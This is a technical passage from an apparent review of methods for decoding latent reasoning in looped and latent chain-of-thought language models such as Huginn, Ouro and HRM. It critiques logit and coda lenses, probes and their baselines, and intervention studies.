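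Some answers may flip because a zero vector is unlike anything the model normally produces. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compared zero vectors with five alternatives, including average vectors and random noise, for CODI on Llama. The size of the effect varied with the replacement, but the same positions tended to matter most.

The same study uses its own version of early stopping, recording the first latent step at which the model gives the correct answer and plotting the share of problems solved by each step. On CommonsenseQA this share rises quickly and levels off, while on GSM8K it often keeps rising until step six. These curves need careful interpretation because they can never fall, since a problem counts as solved even if the model later changes to a wrong answer. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model guessing independently at each of six steps would "solve" 1 − 0.8⁶,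 or about 74%, of the problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stable match avoids this by requiring the answer to last.

The study traced influence between steps by zeroing one latent token and measuring how the answer probabilities changed at each later step. Most influence passed between neighbouring steps in models that write their reasoning, but it often skipped steps in latent models. In Coconut, it frequently went from an early latent token straight to the last one. So if latent token 2 decodes to 6 and latent token 3 decodes to 7, the model didn't necessarily compute the 7 from the 6. However, the test could miss cases where token 2 affects token 3 without changing the answer probabilities.

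The last experiment looked for competing answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Each step's score was the smaller of the probabilities for yes and no, which is high only when both remain likely. Probabilities from the model's own output gave low scores from the start, as if the model had committed to an answer early, but those from a separate probe gave much higher scores until the last step. The study suggests that the states keep both answers available after the output has started to favour one. But a probe that can't tell yes from no will also assign each about 50%, so a high score may reflect only the probe's uncertainty. The disagreement between the output and the probe is a reason not to cite the probe's scores as evidence of parallel search.

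### Changing the number of loops

For looped models, the equivalent of early stopping is to run the same questions with different numbers of loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested Huginn this way on GSM8K, having it answer without written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 3.11% to about 4.9% as the number of loops increased from 4 to 256. With written reasoning, Huginn scores 24.87% under strict marking of the answer's format.

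This severely limits what decoding can find. If Huginn gets about 19 in 20 of these questions wrong, its loops aren't carrying out a successful multi-step solution on most of them. The loops may still contribute a lot to each token when the model writes out its reasoning, and Geiping and colleagues found that its accuracy in that setting depends heavily on the loop count. An investigator could also choose easier problems that Huginn answers directly, and check that it needs several loops to solve them.

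Better performance with more loops shows that the extra loops help, but doesn't show how. The model might be completing another step of a calculation, or it might be becoming more certain of an answer it already has. Tests with only a few loops can also understate what a model could do with that many, since Huginn was rarely trained with four or fewer.

Running a looped model for more loops than it was trained with can make its answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained looped models on questions that chain several facts together. More loops let the models handle longer chains than they had seen in training, but performance stopped improving after 15 loops for models trained with varying loop counts. The Tiny Recursive Model, a small looped network for puzzles, overwrites correct Sudoku cells when it runs too long. According to *Scaling to Tens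 of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), its accuracy peaks at 468 executed layers and then falls.

Results can also differ between training runs of the same design. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped models could add binary numbers far longer than those in training, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer. The results of a loop-count sweep on one model may therefore not carry over to another model of the same design.

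Overthinking also makes a wrong answer in a late loop ambiguous, because the model may have found the right answer earlier and lost it, or may never have found it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, distinguished these cases with a task in which they knew the correct result at every step. Their models read the rules of a small machine and 32 inputs. Each input moves the machine to a new state and produces an output, and the model has to give the last state and output. With one loop per input, models trained only on this final result were 100% correct after loop 32, 61% after loop 33 and 22% after loop 64.

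The models did compute the intermediate results. The result for input k first became correct at loop k and faded afterwards, so a decoder applied at loop 32 would have missed most of this computation. When the researchers copied one vector from another run at loop 8, the model followed the other run's remaining steps exactly in all 237 cases that could show a difference. Whether the models retained their answers depended on training. Models supervised at one randomly chosen position per example kept 99.8% of their final answers at loop 64.

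Zhou and colleagues also froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer first became readable, while the other positions kept updating. In the models that retained answers best, accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%. When they froze the vectors two loops later, accuracy was 99.8%. The answer was already correct at the earlier loop, but later positions still depended on the updates that followed. So even when a loop leaves the readout unchanged, skipping its update can damage the rest of the computation.

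### Fixed points, orbits and exit gates

Some checks use the model's states without translating them into words. The most common one measures whether the state stops changing. A state x is a fixed point if another loop leaves it unchanged, so that x = R(e, x), where R is Huginn's core and e is the encoded input.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K questions and measured each state's distance from the state after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops all settled quickly, but the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer inside the loop had its own fixed point, so the state changed from layer to layer but repeated the same cycle in each loop. Investigators should therefore compare the same layer across loops, because comparing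 different layers can make a settled model look as if it hasn't settled.

Once the state at a given layer stops changing from one loop to the next, its readout should stop changing too, and later loops can't be adding steps to the calculation. If the decoded values keep changing, either the decoder is amplifying tiny differences or the state hasn't settled as fully as it seemed. Whether a state appears to have settled can depend on the measure. Blayney and colleagues found a design in which the angle between successive states barely changed while their length grew without limit, so the states appeared to converge if they measured only the angle.

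But convergence doesn't show which algorithm a model is running. A model running gradient descent would converge, and so would one that recalled the answer in its first loop and then kept it. Blayney and colleagues even found fixed points in untrained, randomly initialised models with input injection. Convergence doesn't imply a correct answer either. Huginn's state converges on GSM8K questions, but the model rarely answers them correctly without written reasoning.

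Failure to converge is just as ambiguous. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a model simulating a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that updates by a fixed rule, has to keep changing its state, so a fixed point is the wrong goal. Stability does seem to help models that should hold their answer. Blayney and colleagues trained small models on up to 16 loops while controlling how much of the old state carried over. Prediction error stayed steady beyond 16 loops with a multiplier of 0.25, but with a multiplier of 1 the states kept growing and the error rose. Ouro, which drifts, also gets worse beyond its four trained loops, while Huginn's performance stays level or improves.

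Some of Huginn's states circle instead of settling. Geiping and colleagues saw these orbits when they projected the states onto a few main directions, for tokens such as a number in an arithmetic question. They noted that small transformers trained on arithmetic also use rotations. They also saw states slide steadily in one direction, which the model might use to count loops. Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens instead reach a fixed point.

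An orbit suggests that the model may be doing arithmetic, but a simple linear update can make a vector rotate without calculating anything. To support the arithmetic hypothesis, an investigator would need to show that the state's position on the orbit depends on the number in the question, and that moving the state along the orbit changes the answer in the predicted way.

Ouro's exit gate provides another signal. In a separate training stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue when another loop lowers the next-token prediction loss enough. A low probability of stopping after loop 2 therefore predicts that loop 3 will lower this loss. It doesn't show that the model has another reasoning step to carry out, since a loop can lower the loss just by raising the probability of a word that was already the most likely. The gate can also be wrong, so its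 probabilities are best compared with the actual loss after each loop.

### Tracing the influence of training data through the loops

A more elaborate check is to find which loops a training example affects. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) builds on TracIn, an existing method that estimates how much training on example z helped with example z′ by comparing the gradients of their losses. If the gradients point in the same direction, an update for z also lowers the loss on z′.

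Because the loops share their weights, the gradient for z′ is a sum with one term φₜ for each loop t. Kaissis and colleagues compare each term separately:

Iₜ(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ; z) · φₜ(wₖ; z′)

Here wₖ are the weights shared by the loops at saved checkpoint k, ηₖ is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss. Summing Iₜ over all the loops gives the TracIn score for those weights. Computing Iₜ doesn't require a decoder, but it only measures how gradients align. As Kaissis and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that removing a training example would change the model's behaviour in a particular way.

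On Sudoku, influence lasted longer across the loops for harder puzzles. Accuracy on those puzzles also fell the most when the model had fewer loops. This fits the idea that hard puzzles need more computation.

In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, most of the influence on GSM8K came from the final loops. The last loop alone usually contributed at least half, whether the model ran for a few loops or for 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps a hidden count of its loops and detects when it has reached the last few.

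A state that settles over successive loops could produce the same pattern without a counter. Computing φₜ requires passing the gradient back through every loop after t. If each loop halves the effect of earlier differences, each φₜ is about half the size of the next one, and the last loop contributes about half the total. Blayney and colleagues measured factors of 0.45 to 0.52 for the linear part of the update in three other models converted to use loops in a similar way. This makes the simpler explanation plausible, although they didn't measure the full update or test this model.

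The parity experiment in the same paper comes closest to identifying an algorithm. Kaissis and colleagues trained a small looped model to compute whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, using one loop per bit. On the alternating string 0101…, both the influence scores and the model's confidence repeated every four loops. The hidden states fell into four clusters and moved through them in a regular cycle. The researchers then replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigned an answer to each cluster. The table gave the right answer for alternating strings of every length they tried.

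That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the running parity of 0101… repeats the cycle even, odd, odd, even, and so the correct answer depends only on the string's length modulo four. A model that ignored the bits and counted its loops in fours would show the same cycle and pass the same test. On arbitrary 40-bit strings, such a counter would always give the same answer and be right about half the time. The table was right on about 93% of the model's 40-bit test strings, so the clusters must reflect the bits as well as the loop number.

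## Decoding with the model's own output layers

Once an experiment has shown that some of a model's states affect its answers, investigators still need to find out what those states contain. The decoders that take the least work to set up are the model's own output layers. They need no fitting, so they can't learn the task from an investigator's labels as a probe can. Their weakness is that investigators often apply them to states other than the ones they were trained on.

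The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*. This lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate state. The coda lens first passes the state through the model's closing layers. On Huginn, the two lenses can give opposite readings of the same vector.

### One state through both lenses

For an intermediate state s, the lenses compute the token scores z as follows:

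- Logit lens: z = W · Norm(s)
- Coda lens: z = W · Norm(C₂(C₁(Norm(s))))

W is the output matrix, C₁ and C₂ are Huginn's two closing layers, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size.

Suppose Huginn is working on (2×3)+1, and an investigator applies the logit lens to the state at the last prompt token after loop 8. Norm divides the state vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. W then gives each of the 65,536 tokens in Huginn's vocabulary a score. Sorting the tokens from highest score to lowest gives their ranks, so "6" has rank 4 if its score is the fourth highest.

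The coda lens applies two full transformer layers before that last step, and both can use the states of earlier tokens. A 6 in this readout may therefore have come from the state at the closing bracket rather than the last token. The logit lens can't mix positions this way because it uses only one vector.

With the four layers of Huginn's core labelled R1 to R4, few combinations of state and lens occurred in training:

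| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, R1 to R3 | never | never |
| Huginn, R4 | never | in runs that stopped at that loop |
| Ouro, end of a loop | in every run | no coda |

The coda lens on R4 after loop 8 gives the prediction that Huginn would make if it stopped there. It is therefore close to a supervised exit, although training runs rarely stopped in the first few loops. But in a run of 16 loops, the coda runs only after loop 16. Loop 9 never receives the lens's output from loop 8, so a digit in that output is an early answer rather than a value passed from one loop to the next.

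### Opposite readouts of the fourth core layer

Lu, Yang and colleagues applied both lenses to Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, published in July 2025. They used 2,000 questions that combine three one-digit numbers, such as (9+8)*2. They instructed Huginn in a system message to return only the final answer, and included four example questions answered without reasoning. Huginn got only 19% of the 2,000 questions right. They ran it for 16 loops, or 68 layers in total, except in a separate test of loop counts on GSM8K.

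To compare the layers, they ran Huginn once on each of the first 100 questions and recorded, at every layer, the rank of the token it went on to predict. Most of those predictions were probably wrong, given the low accuracy, so the ranks measure how well a readout matches the model's output, not the correct answer.

The predicted token's average rank rose and fell in a four-layer cycle. It ranked well at most layers but badly at R4 with the logit lens, and well only at R4 with the coda lens. Lu and colleagues also counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a whole number, as "5" or a minus sign can. With the logit lens, such tokens made up a large share of the top five from R1 to R3 but almost none at R4. With the coda lens, they made up nearly all of the top five at R4 and almost none at R1 or R2.

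The top five tokens for one question after loop 16 show how complete the reversal is:

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

An investigator using only the logit lens could conclude from R4 that the model no longer represents numbers at the end of each loop, but the coda lens recovers digits from the same vector. The coda lens alone could likewise suggest that R1 encodes a vague idea of answering but no arithmetic.

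The two lenses return different digits even when each is applied to a layer where it produces readable output. Lu and colleagues print the top tokens for three questions after loop 16. The logit lens on R3 puts 2, 3 and 5 first, while the coda lens on R4, one layer later, puts 1, 6 and 6 first.

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output feeds both R1 in the next loop and the coda after the last loop, so it may need a different format from the other layers' output. The fixed points that Blayney and colleagues found are another reason to expect the swings to repeat. Once each layer has settled at its own point, a lens that works on R3 but not R4 will succeed and fail at the same places in every loop. The swings then reflect a fixed difference in format rather than new calculation.

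Blayney and colleagues found a related pattern in Ouro when they used the logit lens to choose between answers to multiple-choice science questions. In the later loops, the lens's accuracy was high at the start of the loop, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. They think the early layers of each loop move the state back out of the format that the output matrix needs.

The evidence is less clear on how badly the logit lens fails on Huginn's R4. In Wang and Reid's test, the lens's top token matched the next token at about the same rate throughout the core. If R4 had been as unreadable on their prompts as on the arithmetic questions, that rate should have dropped at every fourth layer. Wang and Reid used chat prompts and counted many positions, while Lu and colleagues decoded only the last token of an arithmetic prompt. The two teams may also have saved R4's output at different points,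 before or after the normalisation that ends each loop. A layer's readability in a published study may therefore not hold for a new prompt or script.

### Did the intermediate result appear first?

Lu and colleagues then looked for the steps of the calculation. In (2×3)+1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If Huginn multiplied in an early loop and added in a later one, the rank of "6" should improve before the rank of "7".

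They kept only the 67 of the 2,000 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They plotted the average rank of both digits after each loop, using R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens, with the rank of the word "the" as a baseline.

The expected order did not appear. Both digits rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. The curves for the other core layers showed no sign of a chain either. In most examples, though, the two digits unexpectedly swapped order at around loop 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they didn't investigate further. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but allow that it may exist in a form their tools can't detect.

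The baseline, the token "The", is the weakest part of this experiment. It is an unlikely answer to any arithmetic question, so beating it shows only that Huginn was preparing to output a number. In the printed examples from the layer comparison, the coda lens on R4 places both 1 and 6 in the top five for all three questions, after loop 8 and after loop 16, so anyone looking for an intermediate result of 6 would have found it every time. The prompt may also favour certain digits, since the four worked examples in the tracking experiment had the answers 7, 6, 7 and 5.

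A digit unrelated to the problem, such as 8 or 9 for (2×3)+1, would be a better comparison. If that digit rises as fast as the 6, the early rise reflects a general preference for digits. If the 6 rises further, the state probably holds something specific to the question, although the 6 could still be a by-product that the model never uses.

This flaw weakens a negative conclusion less than it would a positive one, but it can still hide evidence. When all ten digits jump from ranks in the thousands to the top of the list within a few loops, the jump dominates the curves and can hide a small lead for the intermediate result. The flaw also makes the swap near loop 6 hard to interpret, because once digits fill the top ranks, a tiny difference in score can make two of them change places. Plotting the difference between their scores, along with a foil's score, would show whether the swap is large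 enough to need an explanation.

Averaging across questions can also hide step-by-step computation. If the intermediate result appeared two loops before the answer on every question, the average curves would show that lead. But if Huginn worked step by step on half the questions and recalled the answer directly on the rest, with the intermediate result appearing afterwards as a by-product, the leads would cancel and the averages would show both digits rising together. Averages of ranks are especially sensitive to outliers, because one question where a digit ranks 30,000th outweighs dozens where it ranks in the top ten.

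The way decoded probabilities are summarized can change the result. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped models on problems longer than those in training, averages one model's decoded probability over examples after each loop and reports the highest average as the peak. Averaging each example's own peak would give a higher figure whenever the peaks fall in different loops. Investigators should plot the decoded probability for each example before choosing either method.

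The expected order also depends on the two steps happening in different loops and at the last token. Each loop has four layers, and the curves show only one of them. Huginn could compute 6 in R1 and 7 in R3 of the same loop, or compute 6 at the closing bracket, where Lu and colleagues did not look. The 67 questions are also among the easiest in the set, where a model has the least need for separate steps. Lu and colleagues' results weigh against a slow calculation that is visible at the last token and proceeds the same way on most questions. Other kinds of calculation remain possible, but Huginn's poor accuracy on GSM8K without written reasoning is a separate reason to doubt that its loops carry out long calculations.

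### A more optimistic study of the same model

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (von Busch, January 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about Huginn with the same decoder, the coda lens. Von Busch developed the lens independently and only later discovered that another group had already used it. The 30-hour project was part of a research sprint run by BlueDot Impact, which offers training in AI safety.

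The main example is 732 + 359, which Huginn answered correctly as 1091 after 32 loops. Von Busch applied the coda lens to the last core layer after every loop. For the third digit of the answer, the top token was "0" after loop 22 and "9" after loop 23, and the probability of "9" kept rising after that. A run of 16 loops would have produced the wrong digit. In a logic puzzle whose answer was "False", most of the probability also moved to the correct token over 16 loops. For a word problem about cakes sold in the morning and afternoon, the decoded tokens included "adding".

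Von Busch describes this as the model progressively refining its answer, and suggests that latent reasoning may be interpretable. The readouts are sound because they come from R4 through the coda, the only combination used in training. The change from 0 to 9 is therefore a real change in the answer Huginn would give.

The "0" is not evidence of an intermediate step, however. The tens digit of the sum is 9, which is 3 + 5 plus 1 carried from the units column. If the model had added 3 and 5 but not yet carried the 1, the readout would show an 8. The "0" may just repeat the preceding digit of the answer. "Adding" is closer to evidence of a step because it names the right operation, but the write-up doesn't report how often such words appear or how often they name the wrong operation.

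The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Lu and colleagues looked for an intermediate result and didn't find one in the expected order, while Von Busch tracked the final answer and saw it improve. Lu and colleagues wrote that a first guess followed by smooth refinement would count strongly against a latent chain of thought, so the same observation can support an optimistic conclusion in one study and a pessimistic one in the other. That criterion is too strict, because a model can improve its answer by working through steps. However, a gradually improving answer can't be evidence that those steps exist.

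Lu and colleagues also present broader evidence, with 100 questions in one experiment and 67 in the other, whereas von Busch shows a handful of prompts. Von Busch calls the findings preliminary. Neither study included causal interventions, which von Busch lists as future work.

### Decoded boards in puzzle solvers

A puzzle solver's readout is a whole grid, which makes it easier to see a strategy in it. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017) describes an early Sudoku network that outputs a probability for each digit at every step, so a viewer can watch the board fill in. The network took about 10 steps on puzzles with 33 given digits, but its answers to puzzles with 17 were still improving after 32 steps, the number used in training.

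The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a more recent solver with 27 million parameters and two internal states. It updates a low-level state several times, then a high-level state once, and repeats. An output head turns the high-level state into a value for every cell. To show boards from partway through a run, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) applies the high-level module to the current pair of states and then uses the output head. This extra pass has the same drawback as Huginn's coda: the board shows the state after further processing.

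*Less is More* (2025), the paper that introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, reports a Sudoku example in which decoding the high-level state directly gives a board close to the model's answer. Decoding the low-level state gives nothing sensible until the high-level module has transformed that state.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* suggests, based on decoded boards, that HRM explores several routes through a maze at once and then drops the bad ones. On Sudoku, it likens the changing boards to depth-first search, in which a solver follows one option until it hits a contradiction and then backtracks. It presents both as preliminary impressions. The training objective gives reason to doubt the comparison with depth-first search. HRM works in segments, each containing several rounds of updates, and training compares the board after every segment with the finished solution, so each board is a guess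 at the whole answer. When a cell changes from 4 to 9, the model may have abandoned a branch or just revised its guess.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error fell smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many puzzles. On individual puzzles, however, it dropped at first, stayed flat for many segments and then suddenly fell to zero. The average alone would suggest a gradual refinement that did not happen in those puzzles. The averaged rank curves for Huginn could be misleading in the same way.

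Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses. Their best evidence comes from starting the model at different points in its state space. In their example, HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started near the correct solution's fixed point, but when it started nearer a false fixed point, it stayed there for a long time or never left. A depth-first search would detect a contradiction and backtrack wherever it began, so this result counts against the search interpretation.

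Their other arguments are weaker. Taking a majority vote over nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and adding easier training puzzles and votes across saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. But voting helps any solver whose mistakes vary between attempts, including one that reasons. Deduction can also produce a sudden solution, since filling one difficult cell in a Sudoku can unlock the rest. HRM failed some puzzles with a single blank cell, but its training set contained only very hard puzzles, and the failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added easier ones.

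Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, prefer the term iterative refinement. On Sudoku, they set the high-level state to zero at one of 16 steps. This lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at the first step and 26.0 at the last. Inserting the high-level state from another puzzle pushed the output towards that puzzle's given digits. These interventions show that the high-level state carries information about the solution, which the decoded boards alone couldn't establish. But the steady improvement they report is again an average over puzzles, so it doesn't contradict the sudden jumps that Ren and Liu saw.

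On mazes, the high-level state gives the clearest pictures when decoded, but the route depended mainly on the low-level state for most of the run. From the fifth step on, inserting the low-level state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while inserting another maze's high-level state had little effect until the final step. Most of the solution was also in place after the first update, which leaves little room for the gradual elimination of paths that the original boards seemed to show.

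### A procedure for using both lenses

For Huginn or a similar model, these results suggest the following order of work:

1. Apply the coda lens to R4 after the last loop and check that it reproduces the model's actual output. If it doesn't, the script probably omits a normalisation step or applies one twice.
2. Save the outputs of R1, R2, R3 and R4 separately, and plot each layer's readouts across the loops. A single line through all 64 core states of a 16-loop run mostly shows the four-layer cycle.
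3. Apply both lenses at every layer, and label the combinations that training included. For a solver such as HRM, show the boards with and without the extra pass through the high-level module.
4. Repeat the run from several random starting states. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed seed for Huginn's starting noise, which makes a result repeatable, but only other seeds can show whether an answer that changes at loop 23 usually changes there.
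5. Track the intermediate result, the final result and an unused digit on each problem, and look at the individual curves before averaging them.
6. Publish the top tokens wherever the lenses disagree. If only the coda lens returns a 6, the state may hold it in a form that the output matrix can't decode, or the closing layers may have computed it themselves.

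## Decoding with fitted lenses and probes, and the baselines they need

When a state is in a format that the output matrix can't decode, investigators can fit a decoder to the model's states instead. But the fitted decoder can learn the task itself and return a value that the model never computed. Investigators therefore need baselines that show how much of a readout the decoder could have produced on its own.

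### Probes, tuned lenses and Jacobian lenses

For a state h, with W and Norm as in the logit lens, the decoders compute probabilities p as follows:

- Linear probe: p = softmax(Ah + b)
- Tuned lens: p = softmax(W · Norm(Ah + b))
- Jacobian lens: p = softmax(W · Norm(Jh)), where J is the average of ∂h′/∂h over many texts and h′ is a later state

To train a linear probe, an investigator labels each problem with the quantity to decode, such as the product in (2×3)+1. Gradient descent then adjusts A and b until the probe predicts the labels from the states. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated rules.

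*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens and found that the logit lens is unreliable even on ordinary transformers. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens keeps the model's output matrix and learns a map from each layer's format into the last layer's. For Huginn's states of 5,280 numbers, the map's matrix would have about 28 million entries for each layer and loop, enough to learn much more than a change of format.

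Belrose and colleagues fit the map to the model's own final probabilities by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the model is going to wrongly answer (2×3)+1 with 8, the loss is lower when the lens also returns 8. They chose this target so that training wouldn't push the lens to learn more than the model has. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead fits tuned lenses to the true next-token probabilities of synthetic sequences. It warns that such a lens may reveal mechanisms the model doesn't use, so it also fits lenses to shuffled targets, random targets and the model's output.

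Even a lens fitted to the model's output has a timing problem, because it predicts the final output from an earlier state, h. Suppose the state after loop 2 holds the 6 and the 1, and the model adds them in loop 3. The loss is lower if the lens turns the loop-2 state into 7, so the answer can appear a loop too early. The loss also doesn't train the lens to return the 6, because the model never outputs it. A tuned lens is therefore better suited to tracking a model's answer than to finding its intermediate results.

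Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens for ordinary transformers in July 2026, in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. Wang and Reid extended it to looped models that September. The lens needs no labels or decoding loss. The matrix ∂h′/∂h gives how much each number in a later state h′ would change if each number in h changed slightly. Wang and Reid average this matrix over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. Multiplying h by the average estimates what h contributes to the later state, and the output matrix then decodes that estimate.

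The Jacobian lens is not trained to return the right answer, so it has little opportunity to learn arithmetic. Its weakness is that it averages effects across texts. If the same small change to h raises a number in the later state by 1 in half the texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the effect was strong in every text.

### How a decoder can compute the value

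If a representation keeps all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) made this point about probes for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and it is especially relevant to Huginn because of input injection.

A linear probe can add, so using only linear probes doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a state holds two numbers, x and y, as magnitudes along two directions. A probe can give each candidate answer c the score c(x + y) − c²/2, which is linear in x and y and highest when c = x + y. With x = 6 and y = 1, the candidates 6, 7 and 8 score 24, 24.5 and 24. The probe returns 7, although the model hasn't added the two numbers yet.

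Multiplication is harder for a linear probe. With x and y stored this way, any linear probe that returns 12 for both 2×6 and 6×2 must also return 12 for 4×4, because (4, 4) is halfway between (2, 6) and (6, 2). But a nonlinear probe can learn to multiply, and a linear probe can learn a lookup table if the state has a separate direction for each pair of digits.

One safeguard is to check whether the state contains the inputs the decoder would need. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on chained arithmetic with known intermediate values. Given the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the model must compute s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 and then the answer s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1, both modulo 50. Linear probes recovered s₂ from all six latent tokens with confidence close to 1. They could not recover x₃ from those tokens, but did so with a probability of about 0.85 at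 the position just before the answer.

If x₃ is missing from the latent tokens, no probe could work out the final answer from them. A probe might still compute s₂ itself, since x₁ and x₂ may both be available. But the logit lens, which has no fitted weights, gave s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the latent tokens, so the probes are unlikely to have produced the value by themselves.

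### Baselines for a probe

A probe's accuracy means little until an investigator has trained the same kind of probe under conditions where the model could not have computed the value:

- **Encoded input.** Train the probe on the state before the first loop. In Huginn, this is the output of the two opening layers. In Ouro, the state before the first loop is only the embedding of a single token, so the probe should receive the embeddings of all the question's tokens.
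- **Untrained model.** Train the probe on states from the same architecture with random weights. Any accuracy above chance comes from the input, the architecture and the probe.
- **Shuffled labels.** Reassign the training labels at random among the problems. A score above chance points to a leak between training and test data, or to labels so uneven that guessing the common ones pays.
- **Control task.** Give each distinct input a random label and keep it fixed. The score shows how well the probe can memorise an arbitrary rule.

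Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks and defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, and their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on the meaningless tags.

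An invented example shows how to read the baselines together. Suppose a linear probe is applied to a looped model's state at the last prompt token to predict the last digit of a×b in problems of the form (a×b)+c. The ten digits are equally common, so guessing scores 10%.

| State and labels (all numbers invented) | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| After loop 2, true products | 90% |
| Encoded input, true products | 60% |
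| Untrained model after loop 2, true products | 25% |
| After loop 2, shuffled labels | 10% |
| After loop 2, a fixed random digit for each pair a, b | 50% |

Selectivity is 90 − 50 = 40 points. The control score shows that the probe can often identify the pair of digits and look up an arbitrary answer, but the true product is much easier to recover than an arbitrary one. A probe on the encoded input already reaches 60% accuracy, so the loops account for at most the remaining 30 points. The probe trained on shuffled labels scores exactly at chance, which suggests that the data split is sound but doesn't show whether the probe can multiply.

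Now suppose a nonlinear probe scores 98% on the true products, 96% on the control task and 95% on the encoded input. This probe is more accurate, but its score gives almost no evidence that the model multiplied.

A stricter split would exclude some pairs of digits from the probe's training data. The probe can't have memorized the products of those pairs, so if it gets them right, it either decoded them from the state or learned to multiply. If the probe on the encoded input fails on the same pairs, the first explanation is more likely. Even then, the result is evidence only that the product is present in the state.

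Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity can change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 points against 31.4. They suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Early loops may have the same advantage over late ones, so investigators should compare loops by selectivity as well as accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, limiting a nonlinear probe to ten hidden units worked well to raise its selectivity, but dropout, the usual remedy, didn't work consistently.

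*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label turns the control task into a test of memorisation. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The scores on the real and control tasks therefore measure different skills. Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe that is bad at memorising random digits may still be good at adding, and its high selectivity would then be misleading. The baseline on the encoded input covers this case because it uses the real task.

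### Baselines in practice

*Inside the Loop* applies several of these baselines to small looped models that follow a path around a cycle of 16 nodes. Each prompt lists the connections in random order, and the model must name the node a given number of steps from the start. Linear probes test whether each node along the way can be decoded. Their accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance (6.25%) on an untrained model and never exceeded 19% with shuffled labels. In the main experiments, no cycle appeared in both the training and test data.

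These are good controls, and it is hard to see how a linear probe could follow a new path from a shuffled list of connections. But *Inside the Loop* defines selectivity as real accuracy minus accuracy on shuffled labels, which doesn't measure the probe's ability to memorise. It also probes the embedding, but its probes read only the space just before the answer. That space has the same embedding in every prompt, so the embedding probe is guaranteed to score at chance.

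The probes also picked up values the model had moved past. A node remained decodable, at half or more of its peak selectivity, for about two loops after the path had left it. In one model where the output head could follow the path, the head never gave more than 10% of its probability to nodes the path had already left. A probe can decode a value left over from an earlier step, so finding 6 and 7 in the same state doesn't show that the model is still using the 6.

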